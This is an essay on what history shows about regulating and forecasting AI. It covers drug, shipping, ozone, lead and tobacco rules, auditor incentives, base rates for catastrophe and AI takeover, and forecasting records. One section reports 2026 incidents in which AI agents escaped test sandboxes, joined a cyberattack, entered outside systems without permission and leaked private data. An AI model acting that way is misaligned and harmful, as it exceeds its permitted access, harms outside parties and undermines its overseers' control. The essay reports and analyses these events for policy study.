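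The history of test bans supports the letter's narrower request. The United States began a large programme to improve the detection of underground explosions in 1959, long before it could agree to ban them. The research made tests much harder to hide, and countries signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, although it has never come into force. The signing came 33 years after the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and AI companies expect to automate their research in much less time than that.

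## Do safety rules come only after a disaster?

The governments that argued over nuclear test inspections already knew what a nuclear explosion did, but people deciding how to control a new technology usually know much less about its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

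Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and looking hard for early signs of error, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. A hospital that followed his advice would keep its old ordering system running alongside a new AI agent until staff knew how the agent failed.

A common saying in aviation and shipping is that safety rules are written in blood, meaning that nobody acts until people have died. If that is always true, societies can still learn to manage near-term AI risks after people have died from them, but they can't learn that way from a permanent loss of control.

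### Rules that followed deaths

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and no law required safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

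The deaths got the law passed, but reformers had introduced the first version in 1933 and struggled for five years to get it through Congress.

The 1938 law later protected Americans from most of a much larger disaster. From 1957 the West German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused malformed limbs and other defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the law to keep demanding better evidence of safety, so the drug never went on sale in the United States. But doctors there had handed out samples, and at least 17 American babies were born with defects.

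After a disaster, legislators often pass a bill they already have, even if it addresses a different problem. In October 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his bill had stalled until the thalidomide disaster revived it. But thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness wouldn't have kept it off the market.

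The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the highest category was "10,000 tons and upwards", and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size. Its 20 boats exceeded the legal minimum but had room for only about half the people on board. In January 1914, countries meeting in London signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required lifeboat places for everyone and a constant radio watch on large ships. The First World War kept the convention from coming into force as planned, although some countries adopted parts of it.

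More lifeboats also created a new danger. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, an excursion steamer that was already unstable, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Its owners had recently added boats and rafts, and the historian George Hilton argued that the ship would not have rolled over without the added weight.

These cases support the saying about blood, but famous disasters can't show what share of safety rules came after deaths.

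### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed this loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued.

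In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The original calculation had not predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFCs to be cut eventually to half their 1986 level. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came out just after the signing. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

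The Montreal Protocol is a strong counterexample to the claim that safety rules only follow deaths, because nobody could identify anyone CFCs had killed. It is weaker evidence that a forecast is enough. Thirteen years passed between the calculation that CFCs could deplete ozone and the treaty, and the discovery of the ozone hole added urgency, though the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down its influence on the talks.

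Substitutes also made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and expanded it when regulation seemed likely again. The availability of a cheap substitute can therefore depend partly on whether companies expect regulation.

### Lead and tobacco

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline prevented knocking, the uneven burning of fuel in an engine. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became violently delirious and died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General held a conference. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that lead from exhausts could slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good reason for a ban but recommended further research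 at public expense.

The government never paid for that research. For the next four decades, Robert Kehoe's laboratory, which depended on money from the lead industry, did most of the work. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to control other pollutants. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

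The workers' deaths led to safer handling of tetraethyl lead in factories, but leaded petrol stayed on sale because nobody could trace a particular child's poor concentration to it. General Motors also knew that ethanol prevented knocking, but drivers would have needed far more of it and the company couldn't patent it.

Tobacco regulation lagged well behind the evidence, partly because the industry worked to cast doubt on it. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who didn't. Two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a joint response. The companies then funded research that helped keep the link between smoking and cancer in dispute, and in 1969 an executive at one of them wrote, "Doubt is our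 product." American cigarette packets carried a health warning from 1966, but the FDA gained power over tobacco products only in 2009, when smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

### What separated fast responses from slow ones

The last column gives the time from the disaster or first serious warning to a strong rule. For lead and tobacco, a strong rule means American regulation of the product itself.

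| Case | Could people trace victims to the cause? | Was there an affordable substitute? | Who controlled the evidence? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | Yes, within weeks | Yes, the drug in tablets | Doctors and government chemists | Under a year |
| Thalidomide | Yes, after several years | Yes, other sedatives | Mainly independent doctors, once they saw the pattern | Under a year |
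| *Titanic* | Yes, at once | Yes, more lifeboats | Public inquiries | Under two years |
| CFCs | No | Yes, after some research | Universities and public agencies | 13 years |
| Leaded petrol | Factory workers only | Partly | Mostly scientists paid by the industry | About 50 years |
| Tobacco | Only through statistics | Not for people who couldn't quit | Independent scientists, while companies hid their own findings | About 60 years |

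Responses were fastest when victims were visible, but the CFC case shows that visible victims weren't necessary. In both the lead and tobacco cases, the industry could afford to contest or direct the research for decades. Six cases are too few to make this more than a hypothesis about what speeds up regulation.

AI harms also vary in how easily they can be traced to their cause. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, investigators can often trace the damage to the agent. If a hiring tool turns away slightly too many qualified women, the harm shows up only in statistics, as it did with leaded petrol. In both cases the developer holds much of the evidence.

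### When scientists and companies restrain themselves

Scientists and companies sometimes act before a law requires them to. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Loke looked for their past efforts to protect other people with little government involvement. Loke began with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them for similarity to AI. Six were similar enough and had enough information to compare. The two most successful were physicists' secrecy about fission and the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

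In both cases, events had made the danger seem plausible. The physicists cooperated more as war made a German bomb more frightening, and Asilomar followed worrying experiments with recombinant DNA. A similar effort in nanotechnology, where the danger was less apparent, failed.

Loke also found that self-restraint was more likely when people expected the government to step in, when the field was small, and when respected scientists supported it. Journals and large customers could also help. In the synthetic DNA market, where four companies held an 80% share, big drug firms pressed manufacturers to screen orders and customers. The US government later issued its own guidance, which was weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

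Loke inferred from these cases that people worried about long-term AI risk could do more to connect it with near-term issues such as data privacy and biased algorithms, and could decide in advance which events should count as alarms. A reader replied on the forum that the cases show only that a risk must seem real, not how best to make it seem so. The reader added that atomic bombs and engineered germs are much more dramatic than data privacy, so the same cases might be a reason to emphasise the extreme dangers directly.

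The reader's objection is persuasive. In the two most successful cases, people were responding to early evidence of the danger they feared, rather than to a lesser problem with the same technology. But we can't settle how best to warn people about AI from six cases, many of them from biology, and Loke cautioned that the findings might not generalise.

### Did the incidents of 2026 work as warnings?

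In July 2026 thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed digital environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, moved to shut it down and later paused training for two weeks. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

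Other developers besides OpenAI were affected. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic's models got into outside systems without permission in four cases and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own.

These incidents were small examples of the loss of control that people fear from far more capable systems. OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules,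 tightening its sandboxes and holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

A month later, on 20 September, another agent reached a public chatbot during a test in which it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI stopped its most capable models again and didn't resume until 1 October. Kahn concluded that the August improvements hadn't been enough. During this pause, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documents before frontier training continues.

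Government rules changed much less. In May the White House abandoned a draft order that would have required 90 days of testing. The order Trump signed in June instead asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, The Next Web reported. Trump had said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

In late September, after the incidents, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed, among other things, to make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. That wording probably reflects the incidents, but NPR's *Trump says top tech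 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a meeting aimed at calming wider public fears about AI, amid strong local opposition to data centres.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

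The incidents therefore worked as warnings for OpenAI but had little effect on binding federal rules. When the sulfanilamide deaths shocked the public, Congress already had a draft law, which it passed in 1938. When the Hugging Face attack happened in 2026, the White House had a two-month-old draft that included mandatory testing, but didn't revive it. Two likely reasons are the absence of reported deaths and fear of losing to China. Better sandboxes are also much less of a burden on developers than a three-month wait before every release.

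Loke's finding about the threat of government action makes the voluntary approach look less promising. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development. Companies may still act because of lawsuits, customers or their own fear of an accident. OpenAI has promised to develop standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support".

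Outsiders also can't be sure how much they know about the incidents. OpenAI disclosed many of them itself, but the research firm Transluce found evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Independent auditors could help establish what happened, if they have good reason to report it accurately.

### Why it matters who pays the auditor

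The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors. The deadline is 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By then, the companies must also form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

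An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. The bank chose the agency and paid its fee, so a strict agency could lose business to a lenient one. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

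Inaccurate ratings don't prove bias, because the agencies also honestly misjudged how likely house prices were to fall nationwide. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate bias from error. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more commercial ratings team, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

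Duflo and colleagues then tested the problem directly in Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, and some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter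 earned 35,000.

Rechecking only a fifth of an auditor's readings can deter fraud. If an auditor invented ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They put many of these readings just below the limit, where they would draw less suspicion than a very clean result. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also improved under the new one, so the change didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

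Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. It fell most at the dirtiest ones. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

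The AI accord looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| Feature | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's trial | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The AI company |
| Who repeats the checks? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | Nobody named so far |
| Who can punish a bad result? | The state regulator | The state regulator | Nobody, under the accord itself |

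The old Gujarat system had safeguards that the accord's published commitments lack. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules didn't stop widespread false reporting. The FAA had a similar problem at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety analysis.

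Still, auditing an AI model differs from measuring smoke because there is no agreed measure of whether a model is misaligned, whereas two engineers can test the same chimney with the same instrument. Repeating an AI auditor's tests could reveal that some were skipped or misreported, but not whether they were the right tests. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it, as METR criticised Anthropic.

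Some of the Gujarat reforms could transfer despite these differences. The six companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body could choose the auditors, and a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of their tests. This would give auditors less reason to flatter the companies, but accurate reports would also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or order its electricity cut off, whereas under the accord the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

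## How well have past technologies predicted the course of AI?

People also use history to forecast how fast AI will advance, what it will do to jobs and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Some experimental evidence suggests that past cases help people forecast if they use them methodically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Some experts relied on their own judgement. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers.

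The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used the structured procedure were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people didn't improve accuracy.

The experts in the 60% group may have known more about that kind of conflict, so the procedure might help other people less. Experts were also no more accurate when they were confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which unaided experts were right in 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that gap could be due to chance.

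The procedure works best for questions that resemble many earlier ones, such as how a pay dispute will end. There have been thousands of pay disputes, and an expert may have taken part in several. But nobody has direct experience of anything close to an AI catastrophe, and experts would disagree about which cases belong on the list.

### Base rates for catastrophe

Forecasters can also count past disasters. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events had each killed at least 1% of the world's people in less than a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Frequency fell in proportion to the death toll, so he estimated a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. The count probably misses some early disasters because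 records from those centuries are poor, but large famines and wars have been much less common since about 1960.

New technology wasn't a direct cause of any of the 11 disasters, which Steinhardt accepted as a reason to expect less danger from AI. But he also noted that the causes were either enormous from the start, like changes in climate, or able to spread, by copying themselves as germs do or by coordinating as armies do. AI systems can both copy themselves and coordinate. Steinhardt therefore added 10 percentage points for AI, based on his personal judgement, to the 5% he got from counting disasters, which brought his estimate for the next 25 years to 15%.

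In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction within 50 years. Superhuman AGI means AI that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. The table gives his average estimate from each class.

| Reference class | What he measured | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
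| Other extinction threats | Risk from asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that an AI incident kills everyone, extrapolated from past incidents | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs and other products with serious defects | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that no invention has caused it yet | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
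| More capable species | Share of other species that such a species wipes out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, followed by the other extinction threats. Across all the classes, the arithmetic average was about 4% and the geometric average was about 0.03%. A geometric average multiplies the figures instead of adding them, so very low estimates pull it down much further. For example, the arithmetic average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, while the geometric average is 1%. Freitas-Groff warned against treating his numbers as definitive.

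He also estimated what share of humanity's currently available resources AI might come to control. These averages were much higher, from 16% to 26%. Control in this sense need not be harmful, because people might still decide how the AI uses the resources.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

Suppose a forecaster treats superhuman AI as a new technology. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for estimating the rate of something that has never happened. If people have made n threatening inventions and none has caused extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

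0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

A forecaster who counts seven threatening inventions gets about 6%, while one who counts 80 gets 0.6%. Nobody has an objective list of such inventions. A list might include nuclear weapons and engineered germs, but it could also include railways, which frightened some people when they were new.

A short record of survival is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each of the seven inventions had a 48% chance of ending humanity, we would have about a 1% chance of surviving them all. We could also only observe a record without extinctions, because human extinction would leave nobody to observe it.

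The forecaster could also treat AI as a more capable species. About half of all very large animal species died out after humans spread around the world, which suggests a 50% chance of human extinction. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the others hadn't caused any extinctions. Dividing the 50% by eight gives about 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

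| Class | Cases | Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions, long list | 80 | Extinction | 0.6% |
| Threatening inventions, short list | 7 | Extinction | 6% |
| Primates | About 450 | Extinction | 0.1% |
| Great apes | 8 | Extinction | 6% |
| Humans alone | 1 | Extinction | 50% |
| Spanish expeditions in the Americas | 8 to 14 | Conquest | 14 to 25% |

The last row is based on the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro and on Kokotajlo's guess that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions failed. It treats AI as a more capable society. The conquered peoples survived, so the row can't be compared directly with the others.

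A superhuman AI would fit all these descriptions, and statistics can't show which one matters most. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well for a life insurer, who can look up thousands of people of the same age with the same illness. But the classes that seem most similar to AI have hardly any members, and the large ones include cases that have little in common with it.

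We could choose a reference class by asking what caused the outcome. Steinhardt noted that humans were unusually dangerous to other animals because they could coordinate, make tools and live on many kinds of food. If AI had similar advantages over people, humans would be a better comparison than gorillas. But the forecast would then depend on an argument about what AI will be able to do, and counting species was supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

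Some critics call this problem "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. He argued that base rates are only a starting point for discussion. His range is evidence against the view that the risk is zero, but it is too wide to show whether AI is a minor danger or a major one.

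### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a more reassuring forecast from history. They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They considered AI important, but called it "normal" because they thought people should expect it to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies and should not treat it as a separate species.

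*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main precedent, and Narayanan gave the example of factories in a talk with the same title. Manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor, which still drove every machine through shafts and belts. Most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given machines their own motors and rearranged factories around the flow of work.

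Narayanan and Kapoor divide this kind of change into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a tool for writing software. People then adopt the product, and finally organisations change their procedures, jobs and rules to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital may buy an AI system in a week but need years to settle who checks its advice and who is liable for mistakes.

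Later stages also hold back earlier ones, because developers learn from people who use their products. *Lab vs. Life* explains this feedback with the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about 20 years. A car that works on quiet roads has to encounter many rare situations on busy ones before its makers can fix the remaining faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Some readers had become more sympathetic to the original essay after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, but Narayanan and Kapoor said these readers had misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly, so they think neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They doubt that AI systems improving their own design would lead to superintelligence,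 because a better design wouldn't remove external obstacles. They also acknowledged that the original essay hadn't made clear enough that societies need to be able to recover from widespread everyday harms as well as from catastrophes.

In later work, they stress unreliability as another reason for slow adoption. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that recommends measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. An agent that gets 90% of orders right may still be unusable if nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong.

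*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't prove AI belongs with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference from electricity, because slow adoption in factories is evidence about how long a hospital might take to reorganise, but not about whether a much more capable AI would stay under control. Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about safety, and they acknowledge that someone could agree with their economic case without accepting those arguments.

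Their premise that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed" already needs qualifying. The OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during testing, before any customer had adopted them. A developer that uses a model for its own work can also skip most of the stages that slow a hospital's adoption of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. ForecastBench is the institute's test comparing AI and human forecasts.

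Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters couldn't discuss questions or update their answers, which they normally do. Even if the institute is right, matching individual superforecasters is not the same as outperforming teams of them. The prediction therefore still stands, but by a much smaller margin than in 2025.

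### Forecasts of AI progress

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts, then tried to persuade each other. The institute later checked the forecasts on four of the AI questions. Three were about how well models would do on standard tests, and one was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

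AI did better than most participants expected on all four. The headline of Dylan Matthews's article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) described them as "all wrong". Superforecasters had given the results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*. AI systems succeeded on the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

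One result that had a 25% chance wouldn't prove a forecaster wrong, because such events happen quite often. The four results weren't independent, because the same advances in training helped with all of them. If they had been independent, all four would have happened only about 0.4% of the time at a 24.6% chance each, and about 0.01% of the time at 9.7% each. The experts were less wrong, though we can't tell from four related questions how much better they would be in general.

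Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

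| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
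| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Task length means the time a task would take a skilled person, and the revenue figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both test scores, so the typical forecast missed by even more. The maths forecast was the median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Less than two years later, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although formally validating the result could take several years.

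Even some bold forecasts were too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI quickly automating its own development. It projected yearly revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd reported that events overall had moved only 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's and chose which ones to discuss, so his list isn't a random sample. Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, but models reached 72.6%. Their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were 20 percentage points too low.

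Forecasts that AI won't be able to do something can also fail quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for the year, including one that AI wouldn't play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. By June, Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

Most forecasters didn't publish their reasoning, so we can't blame all of these errors on comparisons with electricity or other old technologies. But superforecasters usually start from base rates, and Todd's account of his mistakes suggests how relying on the past misled people. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, but progress followed the newer trend. He faced the reference-class problem again, this time in choosing which years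 of AI's own history to use.

Superforecasters weren't always the most cautious group. Their median estimate for when AI would match them at forecasting was 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Perhaps superforecasters judged progress better in the field they knew best.

### Jobs and the economy

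Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a different record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* on the conservative website Townhall, reported that radiologists are still in demand and that Hinton has conceded he was wrong. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals took time to fit the software into their work, a kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

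Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 was also more accurate about technology than about society. Narayanan and Kapoor called its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo acknowledged that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

Adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. Narayanan cited figures in a talk showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Todd reported that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

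The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. It found no significant change in earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

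The studies don't necessarily conflict. A firm that stops hiring beginners can leave its existing staff's pay and hours unchanged, so the averages could stay steady while young people have serious trouble finding work. The American decline might also have other causes, such as firms cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. Both studies cover a period before the much more capable agents of 2026.

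Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI still hadn't had large effects on GDP or overall employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. A month later, in a talk to historians published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel argued that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Electricity has therefore been a better guide to AI's effect on the economy than to the pace of AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a change lasting decades, and less than two years have passed since they published their essay. The economy could look fairly normal in late 2026 even if AI were about to transform it quickly. Slow adoption would be a much better explanation than it is now if industries had had capable, reliable agents for several years and still hadn't reorganised around them.

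### Nobody has scored the odds of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The experts' better record on AI progress is only a weak reason to take their estimate more seriously. Recent trends are most of what a forecaster needs to know to predict a test score, but predicting extinction also requires a view on whether developers can control very capable systems and whether people could recover from a failure.

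Waiting until 2100 won't settle the dispute between the superforecasters and the experts either. No one could compare the forecasts if humanity had gone extinct, and 78 years of survival would barely favour the superforecasters. They gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.03.

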